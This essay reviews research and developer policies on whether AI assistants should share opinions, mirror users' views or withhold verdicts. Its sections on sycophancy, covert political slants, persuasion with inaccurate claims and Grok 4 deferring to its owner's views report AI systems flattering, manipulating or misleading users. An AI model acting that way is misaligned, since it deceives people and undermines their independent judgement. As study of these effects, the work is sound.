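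A first answer probably influences people less on familiar moral questions, because few people come to them without any leaning. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier findings that people take less advice when they are confident in their own first judgement, and that they often prefer human judgement to an algorithm's on matters of intuition. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to allocate a charitable donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. The AI gave more facts and justified its recommendations more often than the human advisers, but people's final decisions didn't differ between the three groups. The AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amounts on average (£36.70 and £35.90), which helps explain why their advice had similar results. This would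 explain why neither group differed from the group that got no advice only if people were already inclined to give about that much.

Anchoring is likely to matter more on public questions that people have barely considered, such as an obscure measure on a local ballot. A voter with no leaning has no view of their own to compare with the assistant's answer. They are much like someone who has forgotten the colour of the turtle, except that they can't look up the right answer afterwards.

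In the doctorate example, the user knows far more than the assistant about what they want, so it is useful to have their own first guess to compare with the assistant's opinion. There is less reason to make someone guess whether antibiotics shorten a cold, because the assistant's answer is reliable and a user who fully adopts it has learned something.

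## How far an assistant's opinion moves people

An assistant can influence a user's opinion by arguing for or leaning towards a view, or by agreeing with one the user has already stated. Researchers have tested both in large experiments. An assistant's arguments typically shift political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and the shift is only slightly larger when the assistant knows the user's own view. Agreement leaves people surer of themselves than criticism does. But compared with no assistant at all, a mildly sycophantic assistant moved people away from their first leanings.

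### When the assistant argues for a view

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiment. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities recruited 76,977 UK adults and instructed 19 models to change participants' minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

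Compared with the control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. Those who initially disagreed with it moved 15.2 points, partly because they had more room to move. If the opponent in the city-centre example rated closure at 30 out of 100, a shift of that size would leave them at about 45, still slightly against it. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

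An assistant that just answers a question would probably move people less than these models, which were trying to persuade. Reading a 200-word persuasive message moved participants about seven points, and a conversation with the same model was 41% to 52% more persuasive. The researchers doubt that many people would choose to have a long political discussion with an AI outside a paid survey.

Information did more to persuade people than psychological technique. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's own moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, but claims were often less accurate when models made more of them. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims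 fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. False claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, though, because telling a Llama model to make up evidence did not increase its effect.

Informing a user is hard to separate from influencing them, because the reasons an assistant gives for its opinion let the user check its judgement but are also what persuades the user most.

Developers have a lot of control over how persuasive a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, a bigger difference than the researchers expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also made a small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o by having it draft at least 12 replies and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The title of a more recent paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans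 in text-based dialogue* (2026), suggests that models can now persuade better than skilled people. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes other experiments in which an AI advocate shifted preferences between election candidates more than video advertising usually does.

### Slanted answers and slanted suggestions

A model can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 US Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 to learn about obscure issues, such as covenant marriage and the Lacey Act of 1900. The model had secret instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. About 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

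The slant still affected them. On issues that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans had roughly four times the odds of shifting further to the right with the conservative model as with the neutral one. On issues that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved towards whichever side the model favoured. Republicans moved left after talking to the liberal model, but the conservative model had no significant effect on them, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

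In a second task, participants acted as mayors and divided a budget between four services. This time, 48% asked the model for its opinion. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Recognising the model's bias didn't protect people from it, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

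The neutral model refused to take a stance on 76% of the items in a political questionnaire, but on policies that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans moved left after talking to it. Every participant talked to some version of the model, so the experiment can't show whether the neutral model's answers were slanted or whether people liked these policies more once they understood them.

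Writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote at least five sentences about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested text from a model set up to argue for one side. The suggestions influenced what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants didn't notice the bias and that the researchers found a similar effect with a second topic.

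Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others repeated the test on a larger scale in 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions among the topics. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale.

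The biased suggestions moved people more than prewritten arguments did, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes the effect to people writing the biased views themselves, which can change what they believe. That can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, people who didn't accept the suggested text also changed their views. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation, that people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and start reacting to the assistant's. This resembles anchoring, with a half-finished sentence serving as the anchor.

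The opponent who asks for help with a letter to the council is in much the same position as these writers. The assistant could change the opponent's mind through the arguments it chooses, even if it never states an opinion.

### Whether knowing the user's view helps

If models persuaded people better when they knew what those people thought, users who stated their view would face a second risk besides having the assistant mirror it. The assistant could use that view to choose the arguments most likely to change their minds.

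The best-known evidence that an assistant's opinion moves people is weaker than it first appeared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

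The 81.2% figure combines the effect of facing a machine instead of a person with the effect of facing an opponent who knew personal details about the participant. Comparing GPT-4 with and without those details isolates the second effect. The original article reported that difference as significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. In the corrected estimate, personal details raised the odds by 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to 127.6%), so they may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

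Hackenburg and colleagues tested something closer to users disclosing their opinions, with a far larger sample. In one version, they gave the model the participant's opening rating and written explanation of it. In others, they used such information, along with demographic and political details, to train the model or select its replies. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point.

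Personalisation can also backfire when the information about the user is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised donations in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An assistant that guesses a user's politics from their memory profile could likewise tailor its answers to the wrong kind of person.

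*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes tailoring an argument to someone's opinions from setting it in a context that matters to them, which can increase their interest. Adding such context is often helpful. For example, someone deciding whether to do a doctorate would want the assistant to discuss their own savings rather than a typical student's.

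So far, the risk that a model will mirror a user's view is a better reason to keep that view from it than the risk that it will use the view to persuade them. But these experiments gave models only a few facts or a short statement about each person. An assistant with a year of someone's conversations might be better at using what it knows to persuade them.

### When the assistant agrees with the user

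Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how such endorsement affects people.

In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised that person's conduct. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that endorsed or criticised their conduct. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after endorsement than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

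| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism. Giving the reply a friendly tone or labelling it as human did not change how much it influenced participants' judgement of the conflict. People who saw their adviser as objective were more affected, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain some of its influence.

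These results show that agreement and criticism have different effects, but not how agreement compares with getting no advice. A one-point gap could mean that agreement made people more convinced, that criticism made them less convinced, or some of each. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. If an assistant withholds its opinion, a user who has just described their own behaviour may likewise take that as a sign that they did nothing wrong.

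### When agreement doesn't entrench people

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without AI. They gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest, or how large they thought someone's tax bill was. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI or after talking to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included their leaning, but they could edit it.

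The ordinary chatbot, which used either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was sycophantic. It tended to flatter participants in all 30 tasks, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. That share was 77% for a second version instructed to make participants feel confident about their leaning.

To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers compared people who leaned towards a high answer (such as sending a lot of money) with people who leaned towards a low one. If the chatbot entrenched people, it would widen the gap between the two groups:

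change in gap = effect on people leaning high − effect on people leaning low

| Chatbot | Effect on people leaning high | Effect on people leaning low | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Without AI, the two groups were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. It narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the narrowing was statistically significant in ten. The only widening that came close to significance was in a task where participants said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. The more sycophantic chatbot left people roughly where they would have been without AI.

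Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Participants who used it made smaller errors on questions with right answers. If 38% of the considerations it raised opposed the participant's view, some of those were probably new to the participant, while many of the supportive ones would have been familiar. They rule out the explanation that people recognized the flattery and reacted against it, because more flattery should then have narrowed the gap further.

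Participants also became more certain of their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The more sycophantic version raised their certainty further but apparently improved their accuracy less. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people who had talked to an AI adviser were not significantly more confident than people who had received no advice (82.7 compared with 78.7).

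### Reconciling the two experiments

The two sets of results are compatible. In both experiments, people stayed closer to their original position when the assistant was more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured what happened without AI, and found that strong sycophancy mainly cancelled the benefit of the advice. The agreeable chatbot in the study by Cheng and colleagues may have had the same effect, with the critical chatbot accounting for most of the difference between them. Testing this would require repeating that study with a group that got no advice.

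The tasks differed too. Someone estimating a tax bill has little reason to defend their first guess, whereas someone describing a quarrel with a friend may want to hear that they behaved well. The chatbot could explain how tax brackets work, but it knew nothing about the quarrel except what the user had said. Sycophancy therefore probably does more harm when the user is the only source, because the assistant has few independent facts to offer alongside its agreement. In the doctorate example, which falls in between, the assistant depends on the user to say what they want but has its own information about academic jobs.

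The experiments also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked about feelings and intentions, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, most of them with money at stake. A person might feel more justified after talking to a chatbot and still apologise the next day. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models did not change attitudes to four polarised political issues, although deliberately sycophantic models sometimes did.

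The studies seem to give conflicting results about what users like. Participants in the conflict experiments rated agreement as better advice than criticism, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use the same adviser again. But in the decision experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users may prefer some agreement to criticism without wanting an assistant that agrees with everything. If so, developers have a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy but little reason to add more.

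### Confirmation and contradiction

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, studied how people respond when an AI confirms or contradicts their diagnosis, a case closer to that of the user with a cold. They gave each of 81 people eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each one, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recorded AI recommendation and then chose again. The researchers had the AI confirm half of each person's choices and contradict the other half.

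| AI's recommendation | Changed diagnosis | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the participant's choice | 1.2% | +0.96 |
| Contradicted it | 45.7% | −0.09 |

The AI's agreement gave participants no information about the symptoms, because the AI confirmed whatever they had picked. They still became almost one point more confident, as they would if they mistook its agreement for an independent opinion. A user who wrongly believes that antibiotics shorten a cold could become more confident in the same way.

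Confidence rose after agreement but barely fell after disagreement, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. But the average change of −0.09 points after disagreement makes people seem more stubborn than they were. It combines people who kept their diagnosis and lost 0.36 points of confidence with people who switched and were slightly more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in their first. Those who switched had presumably lost a lot of confidence in their first diagnosis, but the ratings don't measure that loss. Disagreement had a strong effect, since it changed nearly half of the diagnoses.

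*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found a similar pattern when people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer in 32.7% of cases when an AI disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. Disagreement can lead users to correct a mistake or to abandon a correct answer.

The self-diagnosis experiment was small, and 85% of participants were under 35. The symptoms weren't their own, and the researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct. People who are worried about their own health might stick more firmly to a first guess, or defer more to the AI.

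### Agreement without flattery

Users may spot mirroring more easily when it comes with flattery. Sun and Wang tested the distinction between stance and demeanour by having 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbots either adopted the user's view or kept presenting both sides, and were either full of praise or neutral in tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

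| Chatbot's tone | Adopted the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it was complimentary, which lowered participants' trust, but more authentic when it was neutral, which raised their trust. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that agreement increased people's trust in the adviser's integrity less when the adviser had a warm, human-like style.

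Removing a sycophantic assistant's compliments but leaving the mirroring could therefore make the problem worse. The opponent in the city-centre example might be suspicious of "What a brilliant point!" but accept a sober paragraph that reaches their own conclusion.

Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes to driverless cars. That is only weak evidence that agreement has no effect on opinions, because their test averaged everyone's change. If a chatbot that adopts the user's view made supporters more favorable and critics more hostile, the two shifts would tend to cancel out.

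### One opinion for many people

Even a small effect could matter if millions of people consult the same model. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. An assistant that recommends closing the city centre could influence the whole city in the same direction, whereas friends each influence a few people and recommend different things.

Suppose the weight of advice is 0.1, so that everyone who asks moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant's view, and the assistant rates closure at 70 out of 100. A supporter at 80 moves to 79 and an opponent at 20 moves to 25. The gap between them falls from 60 to 54, and their average rises from 50 to 52. If people instead consulted friends with the same mix of views as the city, the spread of opinions would shrink by almost as much, but the average would stay at about 50. The main difference is that the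 assistant moves everyone who asks towards the same point, so if it is wrong, they all make the same mistake.

Small shifts can also decide close votes. If 30% of voters consult an assistant and it persuades one in twenty of them to switch from no to yes, the yes vote rises by 1.5 percentage points and its margin over the no vote by 3.

Giving every user the same opinion doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. An assistant that does this treats the supporter and the opponent more fairly than one that mirrors their views, but it also pulls them both towards a single view.

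The decision experiment gives some direct evidence of narrowing, because the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. That is welcome when they are estimating a tax bill, but harder to judge when they are deciding how much to give to a stranger, where they may differ because of their values rather than because some of them overlooked something.

Most of the other evidence comes from studies of writing. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites research in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but also more like one another. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on generating ideas, in which people who used ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the model suggested similar ones to different people. Cultural differences in writing can also shrink, as the title of *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western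 Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) indicates. According to the review of earlier work in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), AI writing help can also steer people towards viewpoints the model favours. But people can write similar essays without coming to hold similar opinions.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents debate on their users' behalf. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. The researchers also measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions scored 0.745 when agents wrote them on their own and 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. Asking users what they think therefore seems to preserve some of their differences.

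Using several assistants might also help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that assistants with different roles might expose writers to a wider range of ideas, but could also distract them. In *Habermolt*, however, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a greater variety of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar (0.747). Giving agents longer profiles of their users didn't make the opinions more distinctive either.

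AI can also bring people with different opinions into contact. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed controversial political topics in small groups, with optional AI suggestions for their messages, and could change groups between rounds. As the title indicates, this help can make people less likely to sort themselves into like-minded groups. The researchers found no significant link between how much a person used the AI and changes in opinion diversity at the individual level. These experiments each cover a single session or task, so they can't show whether years of asking the same few models would narrow a population's range of views.

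## Withholding opinions from everyone

An assistant that gives everyone the same opinion could pull a whole city towards one view, so its developer might prefer it to give no opinion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each adopted some version of this uniform reticence for politics. It prevents the most obvious kind of mirroring, but a user who has just stated a view may take the assistant's silence as agreement.

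### The case for reticence

One argument for the rule is that hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its 2025 Model Spec, writing that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

Withholding an opinion removes only part of an assistant's influence, and perhaps the smaller part. Hackenburg and colleagues found that information persuaded people more than psychological technique did, and a reticent assistant still supplies information. In Fisher and colleagues' study, people shifted to the left on some issues even after using the neutral model. An assistant's wide reach is therefore a better reason to present both sides fairly than to leave out the conclusion. The concern about reach also applies to facts as much as to values, yet hardly anyone would want an assistant to stop telling millions of people that antibiotics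 don't shorten colds.

Another argument is that people on opposite sides of a dispute need to trust the same assistant. If the opponent knows that the assistant favours closure, they may doubt its traffic figures and its summary of their side's case, and may switch to an assistant that shares their politics. Judges and civil servants keep quiet about politics partly for this reason. But silence won't earn trust if the assistant visibly leans one way, for example by describing one side's case with more sympathy, because users will infer a view anyway and may trust it less for having denied one.

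Denying that it has opinions may also be dishonest of an assistant. In one of OpenAI's approved replies, the assistant claims to have no opinions on affirmative action. It's debatable whether a model has opinions in the sense that a person does, but if it picks the same side nearly every time someone makes it choose, telling users that it has no opinion misleads them about what may be shaping its answers. "I don't give opinions on this" avoids that problem. In another approved reply, to a user who insists that it pick a side, the assistant flips an imaginary coin and answers "yes", which at least makes clear that the answer isn't a judgement.

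The argument for withholding opinions that bears most directly on disclosure is that an assistant that states no opinion cannot shift it towards the user's. But its choice of arguments can still favour the user's side, and the models in Fu and colleagues' study left out one side's case more often when they knew the user's opinion. Withholding opinions would not correct this and might make it harder to detect, because researchers would have no stated opinions to compare. They would have to compare which arguments supporters and opponents were given, in what order and at what length.

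A model that treats itself as having no opinion may also give users someone else's. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering questions on controversial subjects. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion because it was an AI, then looked for what xAI or Musk might think so that it could align itself with the company.

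### What developers ask of their models

In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI set different rules for different kinds of question. On factual questions, the model should follow the strongest evidence. On matters of taste, such as whether anchovy ice cream is nice, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. It should also avoid false neutrality where no serious disagreement exists. For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should say yes.

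These exceptions are sensible, but they show that a developer can't avoid moral judgement by telling a model to withhold its opinions. Somebody has to decide which moral questions remain open, and people disagree about that too. For example, many opponents of euthanasia think it violates human rights, and many supporters think a ban does.

OpenAI also told the model never to avoid a subject just because it was controversial, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda" that implicitly supports the status quo. Discussing a topic without giving a verdict is different from refusing to discuss it, but the argument gives some reason to avoid both. If the evidence clearly favoured closing the city centre and the assistant only listed considerations, the streets might be more likely to stay as they were.

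For factual questions, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. Silence is therefore better than answering only when the risk of error is high enough. Suppose a right answer does one unit of good, a wrong answer does h units of harm, silence does neither, and the assistant has a probability p of being right. It should answer if:

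p > h ÷ (1 + h)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer when it is more than 75% sure. It is much surer than that about whether antibiotics treat colds. The decision depends on the stakes and the assistant's confidence, and the user's opinion affects that confidence only to the extent that it is evidence. The formula is of little use for questions about affirmative action, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what would count as a right answer.

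OpenAI's guidance on affirmative action approves a reply that ends by asking for the user's take. The question gets the user to disclose a view that the assistant may then mirror, and a user who answers it probably expects a response to what they said. OpenAI's rule against changing a stance solely to agree does little to prevent mirroring here, since the assistant has no stance to keep. OpenAI did reject the crudest form of mirroring. An assistant asked whether it prefers the current or the former president must not reply that it likes whichever one the user likes.

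These rules seem to have changed little over the following year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Model Spec in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to the guidance on opinions. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which presumably applies when a user assumes that antibiotics shorten a cold.

According to a Taiwanese news report, 林's *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026), the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's model behavior guidelines lets users ask the model to take a side, but the model shouldn't adopt a viewpoint by guessing what they prefer. Under that rule, remembering a month of a user's questions about parking would not entitle the model to argue against closure. This is the closest OpenAI comes to saying whether it should matter that a user has disclosed an opinion.

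The new Model Spec may be a smaller move towards open sharing than it seems, because users and developers could already override the objectivity default in 2025. Mowshowitz considers it similar to the old version in both philosophy and practice.

OpenAI also made human agency one of the new version's five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under a more specific passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model can point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help them reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. It could therefore tell the would-be doctoral student that their savings will run out in the third year. The passage leaves open whether it could add that, on balance,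 they should keep their job.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not by default volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, much as most professionals who deal with the public don't. When someone asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic also condemns giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate someone, which it calls epistemic cowardice.

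An assistant can withhold its opinion by declining openly or by being vague, but only vagueness hides that it is doing so. When the opponent asks about closure, Claude can say "I'd rather not give my own view on this", and they will know that it is holding back. If it says "There are many perspectives" when it is nearly sure that one of them is right, they will think the evidence is evenly balanced.

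Google's public account of its approach to Gemini, as it stood in 2025, was unusual because it mentioned whether the user had given an opinion. It said that Gemini should respond with a range of views if someone asks for its "opinion" without sharing their own, and that it should avoid judging the user's point of view. The silent user would therefore hear several views on closure. Google did not say what the supporter and the opponent should hear, and a model that tries not to judge either of them could easily end up agreeing with both.

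xAI took nearly the opposite approach. After the episode with Musk's views, it changed Grok's published instructions so that its answers should come from its own analysis rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. When a user asks for such preferences, Grok should give its own reasoned perspective. Of the four companies' rules, this is the closest to open sharing.

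### Testing for neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A model then graded the replies for five faults: expressing political opinions as the assistant's own, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to engage without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did.

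This test varies the user's apparent view, though more through phrasing than outright statements like the opponent's. But it counts any political opinion the model expresses as its own as a fault, so it partly measures whether the model obeys OpenAI's rule of reticence. A model that gave every user the same well-argued opinion would score worse than one that gave none. The graders also scored each reply separately, so the test doesn't directly check whether users on opposite sides get the same answer.

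*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. The prompts in each pair approached the same topic from opposite political sides, for example by asking for persuasive essays for and against a policy. A model graded whether the two replies were equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

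Anthropic mostly varied what the user asked for, not what the user believed. This is a reasonable test of whether a model serves one side better than the other, but a poor test for mirroring. A model that praised closure to the supporter and attacked it to the opponent with equal skill could score high for even-handedness. It might do worse on a separate measure of how often replies acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did this in 46% of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%.

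A US executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets a standard of neutrality for the models the government buys. It tells developers not to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order therefore doesn't require models to withhold opinions from everyone, since a federal employee who asks a model for its judgement on a policy has prompted it. The order also lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt and specifications.

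The phrase "prompted by" could also cover mirroring. If an employee writes that a policy is a mistake and the model agrees, the employee has in a sense prompted the judgement. The order targets slants that developers add deliberately, whereas mirroring is mostly an unintended result of training. A model that told each employee what they already believed might comply with this clause, although it would probably break the order's separate requirement to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis.

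### Teachers, doctors and genetic counsellors

People in several professions have argued for decades about whether to share their opinions with those they serve. *Discussing Controversial Issues* (Kelly, 1986) describes four positions a teacher can take. Under exclusive neutrality, the teacher keeps controversial issues out of the classroom. Under exclusive partiality, the teacher tries to persuade pupils to take one side. Under neutral impartiality, the class discusses the issue fairly, but the teacher keeps their own view private. This is close to uniform reticence. Kelly preferred committed impartiality, in which teachers state their view but ensure rival views get a fair hearing and encourage pupils to criticise the teacher's. An assistant could do the same by giving its opinion with the best case against it.

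Hess and McAvoy (2015), in *The Political Classroom*, drew on a study of about 1,000 high school students in three Midwestern states. Students distinguished between teachers who shared a view and teachers who pushed one, and they mainly minded the pushing. Hess and McAvoy concluded that teachers should use their professional judgement about whether to disclose their views instead of following one rule. They also warned of what they called political seepage, where a teacher who never formally states a view lets it show through jokes and sarcastic remarks. An assistant that withholds its opinions could similarly reveal them through a loaded adjective or a grudging summary of one side.

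Teachers have reasons to withhold their opinions that don't apply to an assistant. Their pupils are young, have to attend and depend on them for grades, so a pupil may agree out of caution. An adult who asks an assistant about city traffic can end the conversation. But a teacher can't easily tell supporters and opponents different things, as an assistant could in private chats, because both groups hear the teacher's opinion and each other's replies.

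Patients often ask doctors, "What would you do?" For *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) sent US doctors one of two imaginary cases. One case described two operations for colon cancer, one with a higher death rate and the other more likely to leave survivors with lasting complications. Of the doctors who imagined being the patient, 37.8% chose the operation with the higher death rate, while 24.5% of those advising a patient recommended it. In the other case, about a treatment for bird flu, the figures for the option with the higher death rate were 62.9% and 48.5%.

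So "What would you do?" and "What should I do?" can have different answers even when the same kind of person answers both. An assistant can't sensibly answer the first question, because it has no career to leave and no savings to spend. When the would-be doctoral student asks what it would do, the assistant has to treat that as a request for advice. A doctor has also usually examined the patient and is legally responsible for the advice. The assistant knows only what the user has written, which is a better reason for caution when the question is two sentences long than when it is detailed.

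Some patients and families want a doctor's recommendation and others don't. White and colleagues (2009) asked 169 people making decisions for seriously ill relatives in intensive care whether a doctor should recommend for or against continuing life support. About 56% preferred a doctor who gave a recommendation and 42% preferred one who didn't, so any uniform rule would have disappointed a large share of them. Doctors can ask people which they prefer, and so can assistants. An assistant's willingness to give an opinion would then depend on whether the user wants one, not on which opinion the user already holds.

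Genetic counselling has probably gone furthest in making reticence a professional ideal. Counsellors who discuss inherited diseases and pregnancy have traditionally aimed to be non-directive, which means helping people reach their own decision without steering them. One reason was to distance the profession from eugenics, the movement that had tried to control who had children. But Michie, Bron and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling*, analysed transcripts of 131 consultations and found that counsellors gave an average of almost six pieces of advice per consultation and made about as many evaluative statements. A developer that instructs its model to withhold opinions could likewise find that the model still gives advice in less obvious ways.

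The comparison works fairly well for the doctorate, which is also a life decision that depends on the person's own values. It works less well for the city centre, where the user's decision affects other people, and not at all for the cold, because whether antibiotics work doesn't depend on anyone's values. A non-directive counsellor also asks what the client fears and hopes for and makes sure they understand the risks. An assistant that only withheld its opinion would leave out this harder part of the method.

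### When silence passes for agreement

The main objection to withholding opinions from everyone is that silence can itself be sycophantic. The same refusal to give a verdict can affect users differently. A user who has just stated a conviction may conclude that the assistant found nothing wrong with it and feel supported, while a user who has stated no view learns only that the assistant gave no verdict.

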